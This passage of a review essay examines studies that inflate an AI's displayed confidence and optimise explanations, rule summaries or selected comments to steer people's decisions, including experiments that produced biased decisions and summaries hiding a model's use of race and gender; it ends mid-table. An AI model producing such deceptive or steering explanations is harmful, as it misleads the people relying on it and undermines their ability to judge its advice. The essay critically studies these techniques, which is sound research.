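A further experiment on the Art task gives the best evidence on this question. The researchers randomly assigned 100 people to see the original confidence, the fitted curve, or one of two crude displays that showed every recommendation at the same confidence, and so gave no information about which were more reliable. One crude display always put the AI's marker halfway along its side of the slider, and the other put it almost at the end. After adjusting for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 19.0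 points with the original confidence, 28.5 with the fitted curve, 26.5 with the halfway marker and 29.1 with the extreme one.

On this task, a display that made the AI look almost certain about everything worked as well as the one designed using the behaviour model. The fitted curve led more people to move their markers, and Vodrahalli and colleagues prefer it for that reason. But for accuracy, the model seems to have added little beyond the finding that the AI should look more confident.

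There is a reasonable argument for getting people to follow AI advice somewhat more often. The paper's appendix describes a hypothetical person who follows advice only when the AI's confidence exceeds their own by at least 10 points. If this person is 70% confident, they ignore an AI that is 75% confident, even though the AI is more likely to be right. Displaying the AI's confidence as slightly more than 80% corrects the mistake. In this example, the best display doesn't raise the AI's confidence when it is very low, because following that advice would do more harm than good. The fitted curve can't do that, since a large β inflates low confidence too.

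The experiment also favoured following the advice. The advice was an average of other people's answers, so it tended to be wrong on questions that most people get wrong, which gave participants few chances to correct it. It was wrong on only about three of the 32 Art questions.

The results were different where people had more to contribute. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to say which of three US cities a photograph showed. People working alone were right 65.1% of the time, and the AI was right 70% of the time. The researchers set the AI's average confidence to 60%, 70% or 80% for different groups. At 70%, which matched the AI's accuracy, advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points, taking a typical participant well above the AI. At 80%, the gain was only 7.2 points. People followed wrong advice 41% of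 the time instead of 28%, while the paper's measure of how often they rejected correct advice hardly changed. The researchers didn't use a behaviour model to optimise the display, so the experiment doesn't refute the method, but it shows that overstating confidence can make decisions worse when the AI is only slightly better than the person.

Another way to adjust confidence is to use a theory of how people perceive probabilities. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) uses prospect theory, which holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Under the curve chosen in the paper, people treat a stated 90% as about 79%. To offset this distortion, the program raises high probabilities and lowers low ones before showing them. In experiments on rain forecasts (150 people) and loans (175 people), people's decisions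 followed the AI's predictions more closely with this correction than with calibration alone, which made almost no difference. People did not report trusting the AI more, however. The study measured how closely decisions followed the AI, not how good they were, so here too people may have deferred to the AI more without deciding better.

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that calibrated advice may be better in some situations and that their results need testing in other settings. Li, Yang and colleagues ask whether even well-meant changes to an AI's confidence should be allowed.

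### When calibrated confidence is not enough

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that even a rational person may not make the best decisions when an AI's confidence is calibrated. "Rational" here means that a person who would choose an action at some level of confidence would still choose it if their own confidence or the AI's were higher. Both this result and the remedy of overstating confidence are strange, because we would expect a rational person to do best with accurate information.

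Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat each of 400 patients. She is confident that half of them would benefit and doubtful about the other half. For each patient, the AI shows either a 40% or a 60% chance of benefit. The table gives the number who would actually benefit in each of the four groups of 100.

| | AI shows 40% | AI shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is doubtful | 10 | 85 |
| Doctor is confident | 70 | 35 |

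The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients at 40% would benefit, as would 120 of the 200 at 60%. The doctor's own confidence is informative too, since 105 of the patients she is confident about would benefit, compared with 95 of the others. Yet among the patients she is confident about, those with the higher AI number are less likely to benefit. The best policy is to treat only the groups in which 70 and 85 patients would benefit, which gives the right decision for 310 patients, or 77.5%. But a doctor who treats a patient when she is confident and the AI shows 40% will surely treat a similar patient when she is equally confident and it shows 60%. If she behaves rationally, the best she can do is treat everyone except the group in which 10 would benefit, which is right for 70% of patients.

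This can happen because calibration is an average over all the doctor's patients, and it may fail within the group she is confident about. The doctor may also know things about her patients that the AI doesn't.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a further condition, human alignment. If the person's confidence and the AI's are both at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the outcome must be at least as likely in the first group:

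P(benefit | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(benefit | *h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′

Here *h* is the person's confidence before seeing the advice and *b* is the AI's. They prove that if this condition holds, some rational policy is also the best possible one. If it holds only approximately, the size of the worst violation limits the loss. In the example, the worst violation is the fall from 85 to 35 when the AI shows 60% and the doctor goes from doubtful to confident.

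One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. When the doctor is doubtful, the screen would show 10% or 85%, and when she is confident, 70% or 35%. She could then treat every patient shown above 50% and be right 77.5% of the time. Like Vodrahalli's method, this changes the display to suit the person, but every number shown remains accurate. However, the system has to know the doctor's confidence before it shows her anything, and it needs enough past cases at each level.

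The first evidence came from records of the same four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. Alignment was nearly perfect on Cities and worst on Census. Cities was also the only task on which people with advice outperformed the AI, judged by how well their confidence separated the two possible answers. They did not outperform it by the percentages in the earlier table. This evidence is weak because there were only four tasks, which differ in many other ways, and the paper recommends caution.

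Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) later tested the idea directly in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. They had 703 people guess the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65, after seeing 21 of the cards and then the AI's calibrated confidence. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which 21 cards people saw. People in the better-aligned groups were more likely to switch to the better bet when their first guess was the worse one, by at least 15 percentage points. However, the groups also differed in what they knew about the pile. A better-controlled test kept the biased cards and recalibrated the AI's confidence to improve alignment, and the improvement was only about 2 percentage points.

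Alignment may matter more over time. Without it, a person who learns by experience has to discover the right decision for every combination of their own confidence and the AI's. If their own confidence has four levels and the AI's has ten, there are 40 combinations to learn. With alignment, they need to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, ran learning algorithms on the records from the card game and the four tasks. The algorithms that looked for cut-offs made fewer serious mistakes than one that treated each combination separately, except on Census. This shows that alignment makes the problem easier, but because the learners were algorithms, it doesn't show that people would solve it.

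### How long the effect would last

People can also learn that an AI's stated confidence is too high. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), Li and Steyvers gave 200 people on Prolific 50 trials each. In each trial, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the answer was right. They found out immediately whether their judgment was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

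The AI was right half the time in every group, but the confidence it showed was standard, overstated, understated or reversed. With overstated confidence, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, and the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct fell from 62% to 19%. People who saw the standard confidence finished with about the same accuracy (86%). Reversed confidence, where a higher number meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, was much harder to learn. Accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of the participants never really learned the pattern.

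Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation very similar to Vodrahalli's:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of shown confidence

Here *b* is baseline trust, and *w* is how strongly the person responds to differences in confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the surprise, which is 1 if the AI was right or 0 if it was wrong, minus the accuracy the person expected. For example, someone who expected an 80% chance that the AI was right and then saw it fail has a surprise of −0.8. The researchers estimated a learning rate of 0.46 for such failures in the overconfident group, so *b* falls by 0.37. Over the 50 trials, *b* in this group fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while *w* rose to almost 3. A person shown a confidence of 60% would therefore have expected about a 70% chance that the AI was right at the start, and about 32% by the end.

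Because the two equations have the same form, a person can in principle undo the inflation exactly. If the display uses α = 1 and β = 1, someone who learns *b* = −1 and *w* = 1 will read a displayed 80% as the original 60%, and the steering effect will disappear.

How quickly this would happen depends on feedback. Vodrahalli's participants got none, so they couldn't discover that the confidence was inflated, and the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts. If people did get feedback on an AI that showed 80% confidence but was right 60% of the time, they would typically have seen 12 correct recommendations after 20. An AI that was right 80% of the time would get 12 or fewer right only about 3% of the time, so a careful observer might become suspicious within a few dozen cases. Li and Steyvers made the pattern unusually easy to learn, since an ideal observer could have judged the AI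 correctly 97% of the time, and they gave feedback within seconds. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have reoffended.

People who learn that an AI overstates its confidence may still make worse decisions than if it had been calibrated from the start. In Li, Yang and colleagues' first experiment, which gave no feedback, only 26% of people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or accurate, and gave feedback during ten practice tasks. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence, and they followed wrong advice less often. But they also rejected more correct advice and came to distrust the AI's answers,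 which were as accurate as before. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly more than the 7.2 points for people who had received no warning, and well below the 12.5 points for people whose AI had been calibrated from the start. A designer could keep refitting the displayed confidence as people's trust changes, but those people would already have learned to doubt it.

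## Explanations optimised to produce a chosen decision

Displayed confidence is a single number, and Vodrahalli and colleagues altered it using the same curve for every case. An explanation made of seven or eight scores gives a designer much more freedom, because a program can set each score separately for each case. Li and Yin used this freedom in two experiments, one meant to make people's decisions more biased and the other to make them more accurate. Both experiments used the same method and differed only in the target decision.

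### Leaving race and gender out

Five years earlier, in *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) had misled law students with explanations designed without a fitted behaviour model. The researchers first asked 47 students, all at least somewhat familiar with US bail decisions, which of 37 facts about a defendant a risk model should use. The students most wanted it to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court, and to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored earlier jail time and failures to appear. It predicted with 83% accuracy whether a released defendant would flee or commit another crime.

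Next they wrote three summaries of the model, each a short list of if-then rules. All three gave the same answer as the model in 97% to 99% of cases. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the summaries, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
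| Summary with race, gender, jail and court record | 10% |
| Summary with none of these | 70% |
| Summary with jail and court record, but not race or gender | 88% |

A summary can leave out race and still match the model because other facts stand in for it. If two facts always have the same value, a model that uses one and a summary that uses the other will agree on every case. Lakkaraju and Bastani mention postcodes as a real stand-in for race. They had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender trusted the model anyway.

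There were only about ten students per group, so the exact percentages mean little, though the gap between 10% and 70% or more is unlikely to be due to chance. The study also measured trust in a model as a whole, and the students never decided whether to release anyone. To design the summaries, the researchers assumed that people trust a model if its explanation includes the facts they want, leaves out the facts they object to and matches the model closely. These assumptions form a simple behaviour model, written by hand from a survey. Li and Yin instead learned their model from recorded decisions and used it to alter the explanation of each case.

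### A model of how people read the scores

Li and Yin used four tasks with yes-or-no answers. Besides the income task (Census), people judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years (Recidivism) and whether a short text was biased (Bias) or toxic (Toxicity). In the two text tasks, the explanation scored words instead of facts. The table shows the AI's accuracy, the number of people whose decisions trained the behaviour model, and how often that model correctly predicted decisions held back from training.

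| Task | AI accuracy | People in the training data | Behaviour model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 76% | 78 | 74% |
| Recidivism | 62% | 80 | 79% |
| Bias | 79% | 72 | 65% |
| Toxicity | 86% | 42 | 76% |

The behaviour model is a two-layer neural network with four groups of inputs:

P(person answers "yes") = network(*x*, *r*, *e*, *x* × *e*)

Here *x* is the list of facts, *r* is the AI's recommendation and *e* is the list of scores. The last group multiplies each fact by its own score. This is because a large score may draw attention to a fact, and the effect of that attention depends on the fact. If each fact in the income task is one number, the network has 7 + 1 + 7 + 7 = 22 inputs. For the text tasks, an existing language model called BERT first turns the text into numbers.

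Each person made 15 decisions, so the Toxicity network learned from only 630 decisions and the others from about 1,100 to 1,200 each. Li and Yin call the networks' accuracies reasonable but don't compare them with a rule that always predicts the person will follow the AI. If people accepted 65% of the recommendations in the Bias task, that rule would have been as accurate as the network.

The training displays were better chosen. Some people saw ordinary SHAP or LIME scores, and others saw versions in which the researchers had randomly removed or enlarged some scores. These random changes help the network separate the effect of a score from the effect of the fact behind it, but only for displays like the ones people saw.

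### Searching for the scores

Once the network is trained, a program looks for the scores that make the target decision most likely:

1. It draws a random starting score between −1 and 1 for each fact.
2. It calculates the probability of the target decision with those scores.
3. It shifts every score slightly in whichever direction raises that probability.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the probability passes about 90%, or for at most 100 rounds.
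5. It runs the whole search five times and averages the results.

The AI model contributes only its yes-or-no recommendation. The new scores start as random numbers rather than as a genuine explanation. They are then adjusted to values that the behaviour model predicts will produce the chosen decision, so any match with the AI's real reasons is accidental.

Li and Yin add one restriction. The scores must still have a positive total when the AI recommends "yes" and a negative total when it recommends "no". Without this restriction, the screen might show a "yes" recommendation above bars that clearly point to "no".

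A small example shows how much this restriction still allows. Suppose the AI wrongly answers "yes, over $50,000" and the target is "no". To keep the arithmetic short, let the behaviour model be:

log-odds of "yes" = 0.6 + *x*₁*e*₁ + *x*₂*e*₂ + *x*₃*e*₃

The person in the profile is well educated (*x* = 1), works a short week (*x* = −1) and is a little older than average (*x* = 0.5).

| | Fact *x* | Original score | New score |
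|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 1 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Weekly hours | −1 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Age | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Sum of scores | | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Log-odds of "yes" | | 1.0 | −1.15 |
| P(participant answers "yes") | | 73% | 24% |

Both sets of scores add up to "yes", so both satisfy the restriction. But in the new set, a short working week is the main reason to expect a high income, and a good education is a reason against it. A participant who thinks about this will find the argument for "yes" weak and may reject it.

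There is also a problem with how the program enforces the restriction. The quantity it tries to minimise is:

−ln P(target decision) + 0.01 × *C*, where *C* = 0 if the sum has the right sign and 1 if it doesn't

The program uses the slope of this quantity to work out how to shift the scores. *C* jumps at zero and is flat on both sides, so it provides no slope to follow. A sum on the wrong side of zero adds 0.01 to the total, but this penalty does not make the program move the sum back.

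In the example, with Li and Yin's step size of 0.01, a search that starts with all three scores at zero reaches roughly −0.5, +0.5 and −0.25 after 100 rounds. P(yes) has fallen from 65% to 37%, but the scores now sum to −0.25, which points to "no". The method as printed therefore can't guarantee that the scores have the right sum. An easy repair would be to shift all the scores equally after each round to correct the sum. Li and Yin may have done something like this in their code, but the paper doesn't describe it, and they share the code only with people who apply for permission.

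Li and Yin's appendix gives some indirect evidence, in the form of correlations between the sum of the scores and the AI's recommendation.

| Task | SHAP | LIME | Altered to increase bias | Altered to increase accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Recidivism | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Bias | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Toxicity | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

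If every sum had the right sign, we would expect fairly high correlations. For example, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" recommendations and sums whose sizes follow half of a bell curve, the correlation would be about 0.8. The correlation of 0.38 in the Recidivism task suggests that many of its sums had the wrong sign, but doesn't prove it. In the experiment in the last column, the target usually matched the AI's recommendation, so the search would probably have pushed the sum in the right direction even without the restriction. The higher correlations there therefore don't show that the restriction worked.

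Two facts make the fault less serious. LIME's scores were about as inconsistent with the recommendations as the scores altered to increase bias, so participants who saw LIME's scores saw similar contradictions. The restriction would also give little protection even if the program enforced it perfectly. In the example, keeping the sum at zero throughout the search would leave P(yes) at 38% instead of 37%.

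### Steering towards bias

For the first experiment, Li and Yin set the target by group membership and ignored the right answer. The program tried to make people answer that:

- men earn over $50,000 and women don't;
- black defendants will reoffend and white defendants won't;
- texts that lean Democratic are biased and texts that lean Republican aren't;
- texts aimed at white people are toxic and texts aimed at black people aren't.

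They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in a person's false positive rate and the gap in their false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of true "no" cases that the person answers with "yes", and the false negative rate is the share of true "yes" cases that they answer with "no". A gap of zero counts as fair. Suppose a participant wrongly predicts a high income for 2 of 20 low-earning women and 5 of 20 low-earning men. The false positive gap is 10% − 25% = −15 points. If altered explanations raise the errors for men to 8 of 20, the gap grows to −30 points.

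In each task, 65 to 92 people saw the altered explanations, and 59 to 89 saw each of SHAP and LIME. Everyone doing the same task received recommendations from the same AI. The table shows where the altered explanations made decisions less fair than the ordinary ones.

| Task | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|
| Census | Less fair (*p* < 0.05) | No significant effect reported |
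| Recidivism | Less fair (*p* < 0.05) | No significant effect reported |
| Bias | No significant effect reported | Less fair (*p* < 0.01) |
| Toxicity | Weak evidence (*p* < 0.1) | No significant effect reported |

Three clear results out of eight are more than chance would usually produce, since eight tests at the 5% level give an average of 0.4 false alarms. Still, the effect is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests when it says that manipulated explanations "easily" influence people. If a display makes people answer "high income" for men more often, it should raise the false positives for men and lower their false negatives, so both gaps should widen. Li and Yin did not report a significant change in both gaps for any task. One reason may be that the measurements are noisy. Each participant's fifteen decisions are divided between two groups and two true answers, which leaves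 about four cases for each rate, so a single mistake moves a rate by about 25 percentage points.

Li and Yin adjusted for each participant's trust in the AI, which they seem to have measured only after the tasks, when the explanations could already have changed it. Adjusting for something the treatment affects can hide part of the effect or create a false one.

The experiment also had no group that saw random scores. The altered explanations began as random numbers, and meaningless scores might increase bias without any steering. People who find an explanation useless may ignore the AI and rely on their own assumptions about men, women and income, which could be more biased than the AI's answers. Comparing the altered explanations with SHAP and LIME can't rule this out. A random-score group would have helped separate the effect of the behaviour model from the effect of bad explanations in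 general.

### Did people notice?

Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice anything abnormal in the altered explanations. They base this on a survey at the end of the study, in which participants rated from 1 to 5 how useful, satisfying and easy to understand the explanations were, how well they matched the participant's own understanding, how well they revealed the AI's decision process, and whether the participant would trust the AI because of them.

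Average ratings were similar for altered and ordinary explanations in most tasks. In the Toxicity task, however, people who saw LIME trusted the AI significantly more than people who saw explanations altered to increase bias (*p* < 0.01), and there was weak evidence that LIME matched their own reasoning better. When explanations were altered to increase accuracy, ratings did not differ significantly in any task.

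But nobody asked the participants whether they suspected anyone had tampered with the explanations. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with. Someone who found the scores odd might have blamed the AI, or their own understanding, and still given a 4 for usefulness. In the chess study described earlier, people were about as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones, so a good rating is weak evidence that an explanation seemed genuine.

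The groups were also too small to show that the ratings were equal. If ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, comparing two groups of 80 will reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 points or more. Li and Yin adjusted most of these comparisons for trust in the AI, which may have hidden some of the suspicion they were looking for.

A direct test would mix altered and genuine explanations, ask people to pick out the altered ones, and compare how often they flag altered explanations with how often they flag genuine ones by mistake. After the study, Li and Yin contacted every participant who had seen altered explanations to tell them about the manipulation. They could have run a simpler check by first asking whether each participant had suspected it.

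Related experiments suggest that people notice some manipulation, but not much. In *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020), participants saw an AI's classification of a film review as positive or negative, with the important words highlighted. In about half the cases, the researchers reversed the answer and highlighted words that supported the reversed one. The 140 people kept in the analysis rated their agreement with the classification at 3.74 out of 5 on average when it was genuine and 3.58 when it was reversed, a statistically significant but tiny difference. However, most people can tell whether a reviewer liked a film, so high agreement with reversed answers may mean that many participants were barely reading.

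*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) used a more direct measure, though for chatbots rather than explanation scores. The researchers recorded whether each of 233 participants reported signs of influence, such as a feeling that the chatbot had an ulterior motive. In the comparisons they report, between 8% and 29% of people with a manipulative chatbot reported such signs, against 3% of people with a neutral one. This rate differed significantly between chatbots for financial decisions but not for emotional ones. Most people didn't mention any influence, but average ratings could easily conceal the sizeable minority who did.

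Limited time is probably part of the reason for the result in Li and Yin's study. Participants took six to seven minutes on average to finish the whole session, which included a tutorial, five practice tasks, 15 main tasks and two surveys. That left less than about 20 seconds per task to read a profile, study the scores and decide. A loan officer who saw the same kind of explanation every day for a year would have many more chances to notice an odd pattern.

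An auditor could detect false explanations better than any individual user. Schneider and colleagues prove that leaving a fact out of explanations is detectable if two cases differ only in that fact and the AI gives them different answers. For example, if changing "male" to "female" changes the predicted income, an explanation that gives sex a score of zero can't be right. They also used labelled examples to train programs to recognise altered outputs. Accuracy exceeded 90% when the alterations were large but rarely passed 60% when they were very slight, compared with 50% for guessing. Some lies are impossible to detect without outside knowledge, such as when a system consistently swaps its two answers and explains the swapped ones.

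Comparing cases requires someone to collect them. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (2023) considers a program built to defend a deliberately discriminatory model, which matters where people have a legal right to an explanation. The paper finds that if people can't share their cases, the program can give most of them a justification they can verify. When everyone shares, the justifications often contradict each other, but so do honest ones that simplify a complicated model, and no obvious threshold separates the two. Access to the model itself helps more. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's study, six further students could explore the biased model by asking for different explanations of it, such as how it treated defendants of each race, and only one of them trusted it. The group was very small, but the approach seems promising.

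### Steering towards accuracy

In the second experiment, the target was the answer most likely to be right. Li and Yin calculated it with a method from Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. The method starts from the AI's calibrated confidence and adjusts it according to the person's own answer and how reliable such answers have been in the past. If the person answers "no", then:

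P(yes) = *a*·*m* / (*a*·*m* + *b*·(1 − *m*))

Here *m* is the AI's confidence in "yes", *a* is how often the person answers "no" when the truth is "yes", and *b* is how often they answer "no" when the truth is "no". If *a* is 30% and *b* is 80%, a "no" from the person changes the target from "yes" to "no" only when the AI is fairly unsure. At 60% confidence in "yes", the combined probability of "yes" is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.32) = 36%, so the target becomes "no". At 80% confidence, it is 60%, so the target remains "yes".

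This method assumes that, for cases with the same true answer, the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The combination helps more when the two share fewer mistakes. Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of photographs. On one, people made errors in 4.6% of cases, the AI in 6.1% and the combination in 2.9%. On the other, the error rates were 10.0%, 11.1% and 6.6%. The method needed as few as ten photographs with known answers to estimate its settings.

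Kerrigan and colleagues had a real person's answer for each photograph, but Li and Yin's participants saw the AI's advice straight away, so they gave no independent answer to combine with it. Li and Yin recruited another 40 people per task to make 15 decisions each without AI, and trained a network to imitate those decisions. The network's agreement with real unaided decisions ranged from 62% on the Bias task to 84% on the Recidivism task. The table shows how accurate the resulting targets were on the cases available for the experiment.

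| Task | People alone (simulated) | AI alone | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 61% | 73% | 76% |
| Recidivism | 54% | 58% | 61% |
| Bias | 55% | 80% | 81% |
| Toxicity | 76% | 86% | 86% |

The target was 3 points more accurate than the AI on two tasks, 1 point more accurate on another and no more accurate on Toxicity. On Recidivism, it was wrong in 39% of cases, and a participant who always followed the steering would have made the same mistakes.

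Between 46 and 84 people per task saw the new explanations. They were significantly more accurate than people who saw SHAP or LIME on Census, Recidivism and Bias, but not on Toxicity. Li and Yin suggest that people had little room to improve on Toxicity because their accuracy already exceeded 80% with ordinary explanations. Another likely reason is that the target was no more accurate than the AI. The paper gives the size of the gains only in charts, so the targets' accuracy is a useful guide to how much perfect steering could help.

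The comparison is somewhat weaker than in the first experiment. Li and Yin describe recruiting these participants in a separate round, and appear to have compared them with the same SHAP and LIME groups as before. If so, participants were not randomly assigned across all the explanations being compared, and differences between the two rounds of recruitment could have affected the results. They adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but this is much less reliable than random assignment.

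### A better prediction in disguise

The accuracy gains may have come from steering participants towards better answers, rather than from explanations that helped them judge the AI's advice. Because the "human" answer came from a simulation, the target depended only on the case and the AI's output, and was the same for every participant. It was in effect a second AI recommendation, slightly better than the one on the screen. Participants never saw it, but the program chose the scores to make them act on it.

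People may decide better without learning anything about the AI's reasons, because they are responding to a hidden signal about whether to accept the answer. This happens in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment with highlighted words and punctuation marks.

The steering could have raised accuracy in two ways. The scores could make the AI's recommendation less convincing when it differed from the target, and so was probably wrong, or more convincing when it matched the target, and so was probably right. Only the first way requires the target to be more accurate than the AI, and it could add little, because always copying the target in the Bias task would score 81% and always copying the AI would score 80%. People alone scored about 55%, so almost all the possible improvement would come from following the AI more often. Explanations that made every recommendation persuasive might have worked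 nearly as well, just as the crude confidence displays did on Vodrahalli's Art task.

Two more groups would have settled the matter, one shown explanations optimised to make people accept every recommendation and one shown the target itself as the recommendation, with an ordinary explanation. If the second group had matched or beaten the steered group, altering the scores would have been an unnecessarily indirect way to pass on a prediction.

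If a designer has a more accurate prediction, showing it openly seems a better default than using explanations to steer people towards it. Participants who see only strange scores don't know that two predictions disagree, so they can't weigh them or ask why, and they have no warning when the target is wrong. Someone could still defend the indirect method on practical grounds, because a third party who controls the screen may be unable to change the recommendation, and people sometimes ignore a plain number but respond to reasons.

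The same question arises when a language model writes the explanation. *From Text to Trust* used the same kind of target to select among written arguments. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write explanations that lead to correct decisions. Participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. Below each post, they saw two to six hints beginning "Look for", but no recommendation.

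The training followed the steering loop. Volunteers on a public website made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 posts with hints from ordinary language models, and were right only 51.3% of the time. The researchers fitted a behaviour model to these decisions. They then had a language model write eight sets of hints for each post in a new batch, and rewarded it by the log of the behaviour model's predicted probability that a reader would answer correctly. The true answer was the target during training, but the language model had to infer the answer when it later wrote hints for unfamiliar posts.

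In a randomised test with 1,277 people and 678 new posts, people who saw the optimised hints were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for people without hints and 55.2% for people who saw the best of five other kinds of hint. When people guessed a speaker's party from speeches in the US Congress, they were right 61.7% of the time with optimised hints and 51.2% with hints from a model that had only seen examples of good and bad hints.

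This is stronger evidence for the value of a behaviour model than Li and Yin's, because the comparison groups were better chosen. One group saw hints from a model trained in the same way, except that a language model stood in for the human readers. These hints gave the 55.2%. The language model had been right 76.4% of the time with the ordinary hints, far more often than real people, so it was a poor guide to what people find helpful. Another group saw hints from a model trained to match people's preferences. In a separate comparison, people preferred these hints to ordinary ones 62% of the time, but the group that used them was right only about 54% of the time.

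The study also measured how much a behaviour model overestimates the effectiveness of displays found by a search. The model predicted 71.2% accuracy with the optimised hints, but people achieved 63.7% before statistical adjustment. For the hints trained on imitation readers, which had not been optimised against this model, the predicted accuracy of 55.1% matched the actual result. Without a test on new people, the researchers would have overstated their improvement over chance by more than half.

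Shu and colleagues give an example of how a hint can imply a prediction through the way it describes the evidence. An AI-written post about a new job contains the words "pumped but pretty nervous too". One hint might describe this phrase as a neatly balanced emotional contrast, which readers associate with AI. Another might describe the same phrase as informal, emotive language, which they associate with people. For AI-written posts, 81.4% of the optimised hints pointed towards AI, as judged by another language model, compared with less than 40% for every other kind of hint.

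So the optimised model had mostly learned to reveal its own answer, although the format was meant to leave the decision to the reader. If the hints do nothing else, they are an inefficient way to convey that answer. When the researchers trained the same language model to classify posts by itself, it was right 85.6% of the time, so readers who accepted its answer would have been right about 22 percentage points more often than readers with the optimised hints. The hints could still be worth having if they teach people to recognise AI writing. Researchers could test this by removing the hints and checking whether people who had used them judged new posts better than people who had not.

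## Selecting which arguments a person sees

A designer can steer people by choosing which existing explanations they see. The designer has less freedom than Li and Yin, who set every score, but every statement on the screen can be true. In *From Text to Trust*, Li and colleagues tried this with written comments on the income and recidivism tasks. Another group of experiments used an assistant for trading shares.

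### Comments on every fact

Li and colleagues began without selecting arguments. For each case, they gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4 the facts and the AI's recommendation, and asked it to explain how each fact might have contributed. One comment on the income task was that people with more education usually earn more, and that ten years of education makes an income over $50,000 less likely. GPT-4 had no access to the AI's inner workings, so its comments were plausible guesses at the AI's reasons. It was also less accurate than the AI when the researchers asked for its own answers. It was right 59% of the time on income, compared with 76% for the AI, and 56% of the time on recidivism, compared with 62%.

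The first experiment had 134 participants for income and 150 for recidivism. Some saw only the AI's recommendation, some also saw all the comments at once, and some saw the comments one at a time in random order and clicked to agree or disagree with each. People who saw them one at a time had to read between one and three, and could then read more or make their decision.

Accuracy, overreliance and underreliance did not differ significantly between the groups in either task. The researchers suspect that people who saw everything had too much to read, and that a random order didn't put the most useful comments first. However, the experiment would often have missed a difference of less than about 7 percentage points, because each group had 40 to 61 people and a participant's score over 15 tasks varies by about 12 points through luck alone.

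### Choosing the next comment

The people who read comments one at a time also supplied the records for a behaviour model, about 675 decisions on income and 600 on recidivism. The model represents a person's current view of the case as a hidden state, a set of numbers that nobody observes directly. It has three parts, all learned from the records:

1. The task and the AI's recommendation determine the starting state.
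2. Each comment changes the state, in a way that depends on whether the person agrees with it.
3. The final state gives the probability of each decision.

The model correctly predicted 74% of income decisions and 71% of recidivism decisions in data held back from training. As with Li and Yin's networks, it is unclear how much better this is than always predicting that people follow the AI.

The target decision came from the method that Li and Yin used, which combines the AI's output with a simulated unaided answer. The program then values each comment by how much it should raise the probability of that target:

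value of a comment = ln(P(target) after the comment ÷ P(target) before it)

The program has no advance information about whether the person will agree with the comment, so it treats both reactions as equally likely. Suppose the probability of the target decision is 50%, and a comment would raise it to 68% if the person agrees and 56% if they disagree. The average is 62%, so the comment's value is ln(0.62/0.50) = ln 1.24 ≈ 0.22. A comment that lowers the probability has a negative value.

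Choosing the most valuable comment each time can be short-sighted, so the program also looks ahead:

total value = value of this comment + best total value of the remaining comments (or zero, if none would help)

The paper's equation leaves out the zero, but its stopping rule implies it. Suppose a comment about age would raise the probability from 50% to 62%, and no further comment would raise it more. A comment about education would lower it to 48%, and a comment about weekly hours would then raise it to 70%. The education comment has an immediate value of −0.04, but the two comments together have a value of ln(0.70/0.50) = 0.34, so the program starts with education.

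After each comment, the program uses the person's actual reaction to update its estimate of the hidden state and recalculates. It stops when no further comment is worth showing. At that point the person is as close to the target decision as the program expects to bring them, whether or not they have read the arguments on the other side.

### What selection changed

The second experiment had 447 new participants for income and 397 for recidivism, in six groups. One group saw comments selected by the program. Another saw comments ordered by LIME's importance score for each fact. The other four groups saw comments in random order, all the comments at once, the recommendation alone, or no AI advice. The table gives the *p*-values for the comparisons in which people with selected comments did significantly better.

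| Selected comments compared with | Accuracy, income | Accuracy, recidivism | Overreliance, income | Overreliance, recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
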